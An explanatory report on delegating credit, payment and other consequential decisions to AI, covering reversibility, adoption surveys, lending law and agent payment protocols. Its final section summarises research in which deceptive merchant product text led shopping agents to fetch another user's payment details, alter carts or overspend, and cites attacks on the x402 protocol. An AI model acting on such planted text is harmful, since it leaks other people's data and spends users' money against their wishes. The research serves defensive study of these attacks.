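# Delegating consequential financial and operational decisions to AI: credit restoration, payments, bank liquidity and tanker rerouting

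## What it means to delegate a decision, and when an action can no longer be undone

Delegating a decision to an AI system means letting it carry out the decision, with or without a person's approval, instead of only recommending what to do. Banks have used statistical models for decades to score borrowers and flag suspicious payments, and shipping companies use software that proposes routes. But staff mostly took the final action themselves or wrote fixed rules that triggered it. According to *The Mills Review* from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British financial regulator, firms are now moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them.

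Five decisions show what is at stake. Credit restoration gives a borrower back a credit line or account that the lender had suspended, cut or blocked. Releasing a payment sends money out of an account. Once the payment reaches settlement finality, neither the sender nor the sender's bank can legally revoke it, and the money usually comes back only if the recipient agrees or a court orders it. Managing a bank's cash during the day means choosing which payments to send now and which to hold, so that the bank keeps enough liquidity (money it can use immediately) to pay what is due. Emergency lending is a central bank's loan, normally against collateral, to a bank that cannot get liquidity elsewhere. The central bank has to judge quickly whether the borrower is still solvent, meaning that its assets are worth more than its debts. Rerouting a tanker changes its destination or route. The charterparty,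 the contract for hiring the ship, sets out who may order the change and who pays for it.

### Predicting, recommending and acting

Suppose a bank cut a customer's card limit after two missed payments, and the customer has since caught up. One program estimates that the customer has a 4% chance of missing another payment in the next year. This prediction has no effect until somebody reads it. A second program recommends restoring the limit to £3,000, and a credit officer can accept the recommendation, leave it in the queue or change the figure. A third program changes the limit in the account system and writes to the customer.

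All three programs may rely on the same estimate, equally good or bad. If the estimate is wrong, the mistake has no effect in the first two programs unless a person acts on it, but the third program acts on it unless a person steps in.

Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, makes a similar distinction between older and newer financial AI. A financial decision usually involves gathering information, interpreting it, ranking what matters, choosing an action and monitoring the result. Earlier systems took over one of these steps, while newer ones can carry out most of them. Gong sees the change more in how much of the work the software covers than in how capable the underlying model is.

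A finer scale helps because "acting" can mean anything from following a fixed rule to running a whole operation. Aldasoro and Desai (2025) use five levels in *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, which also tests a ChatGPT model as a bank's cash manager.

| Level | A banking task at this level | What the person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Sends an alert when a balance falls below a set figure | Makes every decision |
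| Assistant | Recommends a transfer of liquidity | Decides, and carries out the transfer |
| Operator | Routes non-urgent payments under defined rules | Sets the rules, but does not trigger each payment |
| Actor | Reorders payments as conditions change during the day | Sets the risk limits |
| Agent | Runs the day's payments and liquidity from start to finish | Keeps minimal oversight |

Delegation, as the term is used here, begins at the operator level, which is not new and does not need AI. Aldasoro and Desai point out that banks already let rule-based programs handle simple decisions, particularly small payments that are not urgent. The change from operator to actor is bigger, because supervising staff can no longer read the rules and work out in advance what should happen to a given payment. They know the limits the actor has to stay within, but have to wait to see what it does.

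The scale measures how freely a system can act, but not how much damage it can do. An operator that releases £50 million payments under a fixed rule can do far more harm than an actor with a daily cap of £10,000. A bank that wants to know how much it has delegated therefore also needs to measure how much of an action it could reverse.

### The step that commits

An action that looks like one event usually consists of several steps, and most of them don't commit anyone to anything. When a small business applies for a loan, for example, an AI system could collect the missing documents, validate the information, look for inconsistencies, ask the applicant for more material and prepare the file for final review. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI and Banks* describes a loan agent that does about this much. The bank could also let the system send the applicant an offer and, once the applicant accepts, pay out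 the money.

During the first five of these seven steps, the bank can discard the file and start again, losing some hours of work and perhaps frustrating the applicant. The sixth step is the offer, and an applicant who accepts it can generally hold the bank to it. The seventh is the payout, which puts the money in someone else's hands. If the applicant was a fraudster, the bank will probably not recover much of it.

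A commitment step is one after which an action cannot be undone, or can be undone only at a cost close to the full loss. The loan has two, the offer and the payout. Errors in earlier steps still matter, because a forged bank statement that passes validation can cause a loss later. But anyone who notices the forgery before the offer goes out can still prevent the loss cheaply.

An approval gate is a point where the system must stop until a named person approves the next step. If the bank in the example puts its only gate before the payout, it may already have promised the money by the time the approver reviews the case. If it puts the gate before the offer, the approver can refuse without breaking a contract, but nobody would then check whether the applicant's circumstances had changed between offer and payout.

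A system that waits for approval before acting differs from one that only recommends, although a person says yes in both cases. After accepting a recommendation, an employee still has to open the account system and make the change, and may notice something odd while doing it. After an approval, the system does the rest, so the employee's only contribution is the check. A decision therefore counts as delegated even when it needs a signature. PYMNTS makes a related distinction for banks between automation, which speeds up the work, and delegation, which obliges the bank to decide which responsibilities software may hold and on what conditions.

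### Reversible, compensable, irreversible

Whether an action commits anyone depends on what it would take to correct it. An action is reversible if the firm can undo it at little cost. For example, a bank that restores a credit limit by mistake can lower it again within a minute. An action is compensable if nobody can undo it but money can make up for the harm. If a bank wrongly holds a customer's salary for a day and the customer incurs overdraft charges, the bank can refund them. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo it or compensate for the harm. If a tanker takes a route where an attack kills a crew member, an insurance payment does not make up for the death.

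An action can move from one category to another, sometimes within minutes. The mistaken credit limit is reversible only until the borrower spends against it. Once the borrower has spent £3,000, lowering the limit stops further spending but leaves a debt that the lender has to collect. A label such as "reversible" therefore needs a time limit, and a firm that relies on reversing its errors has to find them within that time.

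Whether an action can be undone also depends on whose loss is considered. A lender that wrongly refuses to unblock an account can correct its records the next day and may regard the matter as closed. But if the customer missed a rent payment in the meantime and lost their flat, correcting the records does not undo that loss. Compensation also requires someone able and willing to pay it.

These categories describe single errors, but software can repeat the same error many times. A bank can absorb one wrongly released payment of £500, but the same fault across 200,000 accounts comes to £100 million, which the bank may struggle to cover. Similarly, the FCA expects that as firms and their customers delegate more, risks will shift from harm within one firm towards harm across the whole system.

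### Waiting is also a decision

Stopping to ask is often unsafe in payments, because delaying one payment can hold up others. Large banks pay each other through systems that settle every payment individually and in full, and they count on incoming money to fund what they send out. Suppose bank A owes bank B £10 million, B owes C the same amount, C owes A the same amount, and none of them has £10 million to spare. Each waits for the money it expects, so all three debts go unpaid even though no bank has sent a wrong payment. If any one of them had started the day with an extra £10 million and paid its debt, the money would have gone round the circle and settled all three. Aldasoro and Desai describe how a shortage at the start of the day can set off cascading delays of this sort and, in extreme situations, gridlock.

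A single late payment can also have irreversible consequences. A buyer who misses the deadline to complete a house purchase may lose the house to someone else. In shipping, a voyage charterparty typically sets a date by which the ship must be ready to load, after which the charterer may cancel. An owner who holds a tanker at anchor past that date while waiting for head office to approve a route can lose the whole voyage, even if the approval then arrives.

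The commitment step for a delay is the deadline after which it can no longer be undone. If the person named to approve an action is asleep or in a meeting when that deadline passes, the effect is the same as a refusal. A firm that installs an approval gate therefore has to decide beforehand what the system should do if no one answers. For some payments, letting the system proceed up to a small amount may be less harmful than waiting.

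### How far firms had gone by late 2026

The most useful evidence on live use in banking is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the FCA. Of the 196 firms that replied, 105 answered the detailed questions about AI agents, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Of these, 80% had deployed agents, and the same share used them to support human decisions. Some 46% had systems that execute actions within predefined rules, roughly the operator's level, and 22% had systems that need a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2%, about two firms, had agents that start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time.

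No more than 9% of the British firms surveyed used agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, or planned to in the coming year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times story. The British percentages are rough because the sample is small and the firms reported on themselves, but widespread delegation of payments is unlikely unless the sample is very unrepresentative.

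Other surveys seem to show much wider adoption of agentic AI, partly because they include pilots. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 52% of financial firms worldwide were adopting agentic AI, made up of 29% that were still piloting it and 23% that had gone further. Adoption was higher among financial technology companies (57%) than traditional institutions (45%). The wording is also loose, since the report describes the 52% as being in "active adoption", while Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026) describes the same firms as "experimenting".

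Differing definitions explain more of the gap between the surveys. The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy, as CIO Dive reported. That is about 58% of all financial firms, compared with 2% in the British survey. But if "autonomy" includes carrying out actions under fixed rules, the right comparison is with the British 46%, and the two surveys are not far apart. Definitions of "agent" also differ. In most surveys the word covers everything from the assistant level upwards, while on the five-level scale it names only the top level. *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) advises some scepticism about claims of adoption for this reason, which seems right.

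Vendors' announcements deserve more caution than the surveys because they describe a product's intended use. Catena Labs, Primitive and Saris, all named by PYMNTS, are building infrastructure for agents inside financial institutions. Their work shows what vendors hope to sell, but it is little evidence of how many banks have let an agent move money.

In shipping, route-planning software usually proposes a course and speed, which the master, who is responsible for the ship's safety, accepts or rejects. Trials of autonomous vessels mainly concern steering and collision avoidance. Choosing where a loaded tanker goes next is a separate commercial decision, which the owner and charterer make under their contract.

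## Restoring a customer's credit

A lender usually suspends a credit line because the customer missed payments, because someone else may have taken over the account, or because of something in the customer's credit file, which is a credit bureau's record of their debts and repayments. The file sometimes contains errors, such as a stranger's unpaid loan or a debt the customer settled years ago. The evidence the lender needs to restore the credit depends on why it was suspended. After missed payments, the lender needs signs that the customer can pay again. If it suspects fraud, it needs proof of identity, and if the file is wrong, it needs the bureau to correct it.

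Software has made lending decisions without a person for years. Upstart, an American company whose models assess borrowers for banks, reported in 2025 that about 90% of its loans went through with no human involvement. The Bank of England's survey showed that AI agents are still rare in this work, so most delegated credit decisions are made by a scoring model combined with fixed rules.

### From suspension to decision

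Suppose an American customer loses a job in March, misses two payments on an $8,000 credit line, and has the line suspended by the lender. By mid-June the customer has a new job and has paid back everything owed. But rent is due on 1 July, a week before the first full month's pay arrives, and the customer is $400 short. The customer asks the lender to restore the line.

The system first collects the lender's own records, which show two missed payments followed by full repayment, and the credit bureau's file, which shows how the customer has handled other debts. If the customer agrees to share checking account data, it can also collect records of wages and bill payments. Login records help detect fraud, since a new phone number followed by a request for credit is a common sign that a thief has taken over an account.

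A model then uses these data to estimate p, the probability that the customer will fail to repay if the lender restores the line. The model may be a scorecard that adds up points for each fact, or a machine-learning model with hundreds of inputs. If p is 3%, about 3 in 100 customers with similar data would fail to repay, but the lender can't tell from p whether this customer is one of them. If the bureau's file contains somebody else's unpaid loan, p will be higher, and the lender won't see from p alone that the cause is a clerical mistake.

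Policy rules apply on top of the score. A lender might forbid any restoration while an identity check is open, or within 60 days of a missed payment, however low p is. Based on the score and the rules, the system refuses to restore the credit line, restores all or part of it, or passes the case to an employee.

To restore the credit line, the system raises the limit in the account records, reactivates the card, turns online transfers and cash withdrawals back on, and tells the customer. A cautious lender can allow card purchases first and leave transfers and cash withdrawals off for a few weeks, because a thief can move cash out of reach much faster than goods.

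### The drawing is the commitment step

A lender can take back a mistaken limit at little cost only until someone draws on it, so the commitment step is the drawing of the money, and the restoration only makes it possible. If the system restores the full $8,000 at 9:00 and a thief transfers it to another bank at 9:03, an employee who spots the mistake at 9:05 is too late, and the lender probably has nobody to collect the debt from. (Some contracts, mostly with businesses, oblige the lender to keep a line open once it has granted it. Under those, the restoration itself commits the lender.)

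The time available for catching a mistake depends on how soon the borrower draws on the credit, and the borrowers most likely to draw immediately are thieves and people in serious trouble. An employee who reviews the previous day's restorations each morning will therefore catch the least harmful mistakes. For a check to be useful, the lender has to make it before restoring the credit, or restore the credit and hold the first large drawing for approval. Holding a drawing raises the same difficulties as holding any suspicious payment.

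The deadline that matters to the customer is 1 July, when the rent is due. A small firm that uses its credit line to pay wages faces a similar deadline every month, and unpaid workers may leave before the lender finishes its review.

### Two errors and a cut-off

A lender can restore credit to a thief or to someone who cannot repay, or it can refuse someone who would have repaid. The two errors differ greatly in size. Let B be what the lender gains from a right restoration, mostly interest and fees, and L what it loses from a wrong one. The restoration goes well with probability 1 − p and badly with probability p, so on average it pays when

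(1 − p) × B > p × L

Rearranging gives the cut-off:

p < B / (B + L)

As an illustration, suppose the lender expects to earn $40 from the customer over the next year and would lose the full $8,000 if the customer defaulted. The cut-off is 40 / 8,040, or about 0.5%, so the lender should restore the whole line only if it expects fewer than 1 in 200 such customers to default. If it restores only $500 at first, it can lose at most $500 and might still earn $30, since many customers borrow little of what they could. The cut-off then rises to 30 / 530, or about 5.7%.

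| Amount restored | Gain if right (B) | Loss if wrong (L) | Cut-off | Average result at p = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | $40 | $8,000 | 0.5% | Loss of $201 |
| $500 | $30 | $500 | 5.7% | Gain of $14 |

When p is 3%, the customer in the example passes the test for the partial line but not for the full one. A system that can only approve or refuse the full amount would turn away a customer whom the lender could profitably serve.

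The smaller restoration also depends less on the model's accuracy. If 1,000 customers each have a 0.5% chance of failing, the lender should expect five failures but could easily see anywhere from two to nine. A thousand past cases are therefore too few to distinguish a true risk of 0.4%, which passes the test for restoring the full line, from one of 0.8%, which fails it. Both risks are well below the 5.7% cut-off for the smaller restoration, so confusing them would not change that decision.

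Restoring a little first also helps the lender identify bad risks. Among 1,000 customers with a p of 3%, 30 would eventually default. If 20 of them default on the $500 within three months, only 10 of the remaining 980 are bad risks, so p has fallen to about 1%. That is still too high for the full $8,000, but if B is still $40, the same formula now gives a maximum limit of about $3,900. This works less well against organized fraud. Some fraudsters repay small sums punctually for months until the lender raises the limit, then draw everything and disappear, so a good record on $500 is weak evidence that a customer is not one of them.

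A bigger weakness of the formula is that it leaves out the customer's losses. Suppose a wrong refusal costs the customer $300 in late fees and expensive short-term borrowing, and the lender or its regulator decides to count that. The gain from restoring the full line to a good customer becomes $340, and the cut-off rises to about 4.1%. At 3% the full restoration now passes. The $500 restoration is still better, with an average gain of $305 against $90, because it covers the $400 shortfall with much less money at risk. But if the customer were $900 short, $500 would not pay the rent, and the average gain from the partial restoration would fall back to $14. A limit of $900 would then be best. A system that picks the amount should therefore ask how much the customer needs, and by when. (Lending to someone who cannot repay can hurt the borrower too, which pushes the cut-off the other way.)

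When employees cannot review every case, they should start with refusals based on an unresolved fraud alert or a disputed entry in the credit file, taking the customers whose bills are due soonest first. A phone call or a document will often settle these cases, but more computation won't. Among approvals, they should first check the first large borrowing after a change of phone number or address.

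### Whom automated lenders refuse by mistake

Lenders rarely learn which of their refusals were wrong, because a refused customer gets no chance to repay, whereas wrong approvals show up as bad loans. If a lender turns down 1,000 customers who each have a p of 10%, about 900 of them would have repaid, but the lender's records don't show which ones. Those refusals may still be sound business under the formula, but the records would look the same if the model had overstated a true risk of 2%.

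A lender can estimate p for the customers it would otherwise refuse by restoring a small amount of credit to a random sample of them. With the figures above and a true p of 10%, restoring $500 to each of 100 customers would lose $5,000 on ten of them and earn $2,700 on the rest. The net cost of $2,300 is small for a lender that decides thousands of such cases a year.

Without such experiments, most outside evidence compares how models treat different groups. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, described its examinations of credit card lenders in *Supervisory Highlights*. Some of the lenders' models used more than 1,000 inputs, and examiners found disproportionately bad outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants. The examiners used open-source tools to search for alternative models and found some that appeared to narrow the gaps while predicting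 about as well. This is fairly strong evidence that some of the refusals were unnecessary, though the CFPB did not publish how many creditworthy people the lenders turned away.

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general, who said its model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, putting Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. The attorney general also said the company gave some refused applicants inaccurate reasons. The settlement is not a court finding. Under the alleged method, an applicant who had always paid on time could lose points because former students of the same college had defaulted.

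General-purpose language models have shown racial bias in lending decisions. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024) built test applications from real American mortgage records and varied only the applicant's race and credit score. The models recommended approval for white applicants 8.5% more often than for Black applicants with the same finances, and the gap was wider among applicants with low credit scores. Telling the models to decide without bias removed almost all of the gap in approvals. Those models are now several generations old, so the figure is a poor guide to current ones, but a lender can run the same test on its own system in an afternoon.

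A model can also make more mistakes about some people because it has less data about them. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that American credit scores were 5% to 10% less accurate for minority and low-income borrowers, largely because their credit files were thinner. A missed payment weighs more in a thin file, which matters for restoration because everyone who asks to have a line restored after falling behind has missed at least one.

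All of this evidence concerns new loans. A lender restoring credit knows its customer much better than it knows a new applicant, so its model should make fewer mistakes. But the CFPB's findings give good reason to test that assumption before relying on it.

### More data, more borrowers and more proxies

If thin credit files cause wrong refusals, more data should reduce them. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, makes this argument for AI in lending in *Responsible innovation and financial inclusion* (2026). A person with little or no credit history may have enough money coming in to repay a loan, and AI could help lenders use more data sets to find such people. Bowman also wants supervisors to go easier on lower-risk uses of AI, but not on decisions about individual borrowers, which in Bowman's view bring "more substantial legal compliance challenges" than other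 uses.

Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, has stressed the risks of the extra data. Rent and employment records can act as proxies for information a lender may not use, such as race, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). If only the landlords in one neighborhood report late rent, a model trained on their reports may penalize that neighborhood. PYMNTS (2023) reported an earlier speech in which Barr warned that machine learning can amplify bias or errors in its training data, and can predict badly if those data are incomplete or unrepresentative. The risks grow when a bank cannot understand how its model's inputs shape its credit decisions, according to remarks quoted in the ABA Banking Journal (2023).

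Barr and Bowman disagree less than this suggests. Barr has also urged lenders to use cash-flow data and AI to find good borrowers among people with criminal records, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Governor Points Lenders Toward Second-Chance Borrowers*. Both would presumably welcome a system that restored a credit line because it detected a new salary.

It matters more whether the data describe the customer or people who resemble the customer. Wages paid into the customer's own account are direct evidence of whether the customer can repay, while the default rate at the customer's old college is only indirect evidence, drawn from other people. Data about the customer can still act as a proxy, as Barr's example of rent records shows, so a lender also needs to test how much less accurate its predictions become without each doubtful input. If accuracy barely falls, it is hard to justify keeping the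 input.

### What American law requires after a refusal

Federal law entitles a borrower who is refused credit to the reasons, but not to have a person reconsider the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that takes "adverse action" must generally notify the customer within 30 days and either state the main reasons or explain how to get them. The reasons must be specific. A lender can't just say that the customer fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score, and the regulation has no exception for models that are hard to explain.

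Under Regulation B, a lender does not have to notify a customer when it closes or cuts back an account because the customer is currently behind on it, since this does not count as adverse action. It does count if the lender acts because of a past delinquency that the customer has since cleared. The customer in the example therefore probably had no right to reasons when the lender suspended the line, but would have one if the lender refused to restore it in June.

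A second federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, helps customers correct mistakes in the file. When a consumer report contributes to a refusal, the lender must name the company that supplied it, as PYMNTS notes, and the customer can then get a free copy and dispute any errors. These rights apply if the lender bought a rental history from a reporting company, for example, but may not if it worked out that history from its own account records.

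Colorado goes further with *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaces a 2024 AI law that never took effect and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers any automated output that is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects its outcome, so a lender cannot avoid the law by having an employee click "accept". It also drops the earlier law's exemption for many financial institutions, which Cooley's *The New Colorado AI Act* describes as "murky".

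An "adverse outcome" under the Colorado law includes denying, revoking or materially reducing a service. The lender must explain the decision and the technology's role in it within 30 days. On request, it must tell the customer how to correct inaccurate personal data and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", offer a human review. The reviewer must have training, the authority to override the decision and enough information to understand the system's output. They must examine the primary evidence and not defer to the system by default. A federal credit notice can also serve as the Colorado notice if it meets Colorado's requirements.

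At first it was unclear whether the law covered existing accounts. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, defined lending in terms of extending credit and did not mention loan servicing, which means managing a loan after it is granted. The rules the department has since adopted expressly include loan servicing and debt collection, as PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reported on 2 December. They also set out when a company may decline a request for human review. The law should now cover most refusals to restore a suspended credit line.

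The act's main exception covers activities that use technology to prevent fraud, including identity verification. A customer whose credit line stays frozen because a fraud model wrongly flagged them may therefore get neither the explanation nor the review, although a person could often clear up such an error in minutes.

Business groups object to how the rules decide whether a system influenced a decision. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) explains that under the October draft, regulators would presume influence whenever the decision-maker had seen the output and the outcome matched it. The company could rebut this, for instance by showing that the reviewer had independently examined substantial information. Crenshaw argues that the presumption confuses correlation with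 causation and penalizes accurate tools, since a careful reviewer will often agree with a good model. That is a fair point about any single case, but a reviewer who never departs from the score across thousands of cases is probably not reviewing much. A lender that records what its reviewers looked at should be able to rebut the presumption.

Enforcement looks fairly mild. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and customers gain no new right to sue. Until 2030, a company will usually get 60 days to fix a violation before facing enforcement, if a fix is possible. The attorney general's office has said that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, but Crenshaw notes that this does not bind the office later. California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day, but many systems may fall outside them, according to *A view from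 DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026).

The American deadlines also do little for a customer who needs credit quickly. A lender that refuses on 15 June and gives its reasons 30 days later has complied with both federal and Colorado law, even though the customer's rent is by then two weeks late.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, bars companies from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that affect people legally or in a similarly significant way. A company can still do so if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

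In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German bank had refused a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau, which argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. Under the ruling, bureaus also have to comply with Article 22. Although the article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, it still applies when the refusal is signed by an employee who always follows the score.

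In February 2025 the same court ruled on what a company has to explain. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to learn which personal data the company had used and how, in terms an ordinary person could follow, and that a formula alone would not be enough. Under the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, a consumer can ask for an explanation and a human review whenever the lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, even if the decision is not based "solely" on that processing.

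The EU AI Act regulates the AI system more than the individual decision. It classifies AI that evaluates individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk and sets requirements for its data quality, record-keeping and accuracy. Like Colorado's law, this category excludes fraud detection. It also excludes credit assessments of companies, so a small firm waiting for money to pay wages has less protection than its employees would have with their own credit cards.

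Article 14 of the Act requires the developer to build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override or disregard that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A separate article requires the lender to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. These rules don't require a person to approve each restoration. A lender could let its system decide thousands of cases a day as long as someone able to intervene was watching, and the Act sets no numerical limit on how many cases one person can watch.

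These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and most other stand-alone high-risk uses. Until then, a European customer who wants a person to review a refusal has to rely on the GDPR and the consumer credit rules.

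## Releasing a payment

Once a customer has credit or cash to spend, the bank has to decide whether to release each payment. Card issuers have let AI fraud models decline purchases automatically since the 1990s, and AI agents are now starting to send the payment instructions.

### From instruction to settlement

Suppose a British firm with 30 employees owes a supplier £18,000. A fraudster emails the firm to say that the supplier has changed banks, and an AI agent in the accounts department prepares an instant transfer to the new account.

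Someone with authority over the firm's account has to instruct the bank. The firm may require two employees to approve each transfer, or it may give the agent its own login and a spending limit. The bank checks the login, which shows that the instruction came through an approved channel but not that the new account belongs to the supplier.

The bank then runs several checks, usually within seconds. It compares the payee's name with the name on the receiving account, confirms that the firm has enough money, and searches sanctions lists for the people and companies involved. A fraud model scores the payment using facts such as its size, the device that sent it and whether the firm has paid this account before. The name check would probably expose the fraudster, unless they had opened the account under a name close to the supplier's.

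A model that estimates probabilities suits fraud checks, because a bank can weigh a suspicion of fraud against the harm of a delay. But if the payee really is on a sanctions list, the bank cannot legally pay without a government license, however urgent the payment. Software can help dismiss false matches, which are common because many people share names.

If the payment passes, the bank debits the firm and sends the transfer into the payment system. For an instant transfer, settlement is final seconds later, so the bank's release is the commitment step. The fraudster can move the money on within minutes, and the account is often empty by the time a request to return it arrives.

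### How long a mistake stays correctable

Other kinds of payment leave more time. Rules vary by country. The ordinary transfer in the table is sent over ACH, the American network that carries most wages.

| Payment | Time to finality | Who can recall the money | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card purchase | Approval in seconds, settlement in one to three business days | The cardholder's bank, often for about 120 days, if the case fits the network's dispute rules | The merchant or the card issuer for fraud, the cardholder for a valid purchase they regret |
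| Ordinary bank transfer | Same day to two business days | The sender's side, within five banking days, for errors such as a duplicate or a wrong account | The sender, if the recipient has already spent the money |
| Instant transfer | Seconds | Nobody, unless the recipient agrees or a court orders it | The sender for mistakes, the bank for most consumer payments made with a stolen login |
| Large-value bank payment | Seconds or minutes after the system accepts it | Nobody, unless the recipient agrees or a court orders it | The sender, or the bank if the mistake was its own |
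| Stablecoin transfer | Seconds to about 15 minutes, depending on the blockchain | Only the recipient, though the issuer can sometimes freeze the coins | The sender |

A card payment settles long before the deadline for disputing it. If the cardholder wins a dispute, the network makes the merchant's bank send the money back in a new transaction, called a chargeback, and that bank collects it from the merchant. The purchase is therefore compensable, and compensation works because everyone involved has a contract that requires it.

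Instant and large-value transfers mostly lack such an arrangement, and Citibank needed two years of litigation to recover a payment it made by mistake in 2020. Britain is a partial exception. Since October 2024, its banks have had to reimburse most victims who were tricked into sending a domestic transfer, up to £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving banks each pay half. The scheme covers individuals, small charities and firms with fewer than ten employees, so the firm in the example would probably lose its £18,000.

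### How agents get authority to pay

An agent that holds its user's card number can buy anything the user could, and the merchant cannot tell what the user asked for. Several new schemes are meant to record the user's instructions. The most detailed is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025 and has since given to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets secure login standards.

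AP2 relies on mandates, digitally signed records of what the user has approved. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a purchase with the user present begins when the agent assembles a cart and the merchant signs the items and price. A trusted screen, which must not run on a language model, shows the purchase to the user. Once the user approves, the merchant receives a checkout mandate authorizing the agent to buy these items, and the wallet provider receives a payment mandate authorizing the agent to pay for them. Both mandates contain the same digital fingerprint of the signed cart, so nobody can use the approval for a different cart.

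Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added purchases made while the user is away. Google's example is buying scarce tickets the moment they go on sale. The user signs an "open" mandate that sets limits such as a price range and a list of permitted sellers. The agent later finds a product and signs the final mandates with its own key, and the merchant and wallet provider check those mandates against the user's limits. These act as hard limits, meaning caps or bans that software outside the AI model enforces and the model cannot change. But the last human approval comes before anyone knows which product the agent will choose.

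The card networks are adding agents to their existing systems. Mastercard Agent Pay gives an agent a substitute for the card number that works only within the authority the user has delegated (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, *SoK*, 2026). Mastercard also developed Verifiable Intent with Google. According to Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, it produces signed evidence of the user's instructions that a card issuer can check for itself, and it shows each party only the part it needs. Visa and Mastercard are working with Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol (Adams, *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce*, 2026). Knowing which agent sent a payment helps a bank block bad agents, but it does not show that the agent understood its user. Many shoppers remain wary of giving agents the final say (Sataua, *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at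 checkout*, 2026).

Card networks authorize every payment separately, which makes them a poor fit for an agent that buys thousands of small pieces of data a day. The x402 protocol handles these purchases with stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. When an agent requests a paid web page or data service, the server replies with a price. The agent repeats the request with a signed payment attached. The server, or a company called a facilitator, verifies and settles the payment before the server delivers the page or data.

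An x402 signature proves that whoever controls the wallet's key agreed to pay a specific amount to a specific address. It does not record what the user wanted or guarantee that the service will be delivered. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) reports weaknesses that let buyers receive a service without paying, or left them paying for a service they were then denied.

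Real commercial use of x402 is hard to measure. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026) examines 15 large facilitators that together serve more than 360,000 buyers and 60,000 sellers. The protocol recorded 136.7 million settlements in 280 days on a single blockchain, Base, but *AgentBank* (Xiang, Perešíni and colleagues, 2026) notes that most were fictitious or internal to one operator. The settlement count is therefore a poor measure of how far people have delegated payments.

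### Authorized but mistaken or deceived

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy size 10 running shoes for up to $150. AP2's limits can stop the agent from spending $400, but the agent could still spend $140 on a pair the user would never have chosen, and every signature on the purchase would be valid.

A dishonest merchant can cause such errors deliberately, because the agent reads product descriptions that the merchant writes. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) tested three kinds of deception on the small Gemini models that AP2's sample agents use by default. The first, which got the agent to retrieve another user's payment details, succeeded 90% of the time. The second, which produced a cart that differed from what the user had seen, succeeded 56% of the time. In the third, one claim about stock or a product's history led the agent to pick a more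 expensive item in 73% of trials.

The third is the hardest to stop because the text contains no command for a model to refuse and the cart matches the merchant's listing. It worked to some degree on all 17 Google models tested, but only 1.2% of the time on one model from another company. Training can therefore probably reduce the problem, but shoppers can't easily tell which agents resist it.

Louck and colleagues also built a defense that compares the final cart with the listing and prevents the agent from accessing other users' details. In their tests, it blocked the first two deceptions without stopping any honest purchases. For the third, it could only show the user any spending they had not approved and ask for confirmation. If the user states a budget, most of these confirmation requests become unnecessary, but the agent can still be persuaded to buy a worse product within that budget.

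In their security guidance, AP2's designers call preventing such manipulation "infeasible" and rely on the user's limits to contain the damage. But the sample agent for purchases with the user present left those limits empty, so a developer who copied it would have to add them. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, likewise conclude that valid signatures do not ensure that a purchase reflects what the user wanted. They found no complete public deployment of AP2 to examine and built their own test system, so it is still unknown how often such deceptions succeed in real shops.

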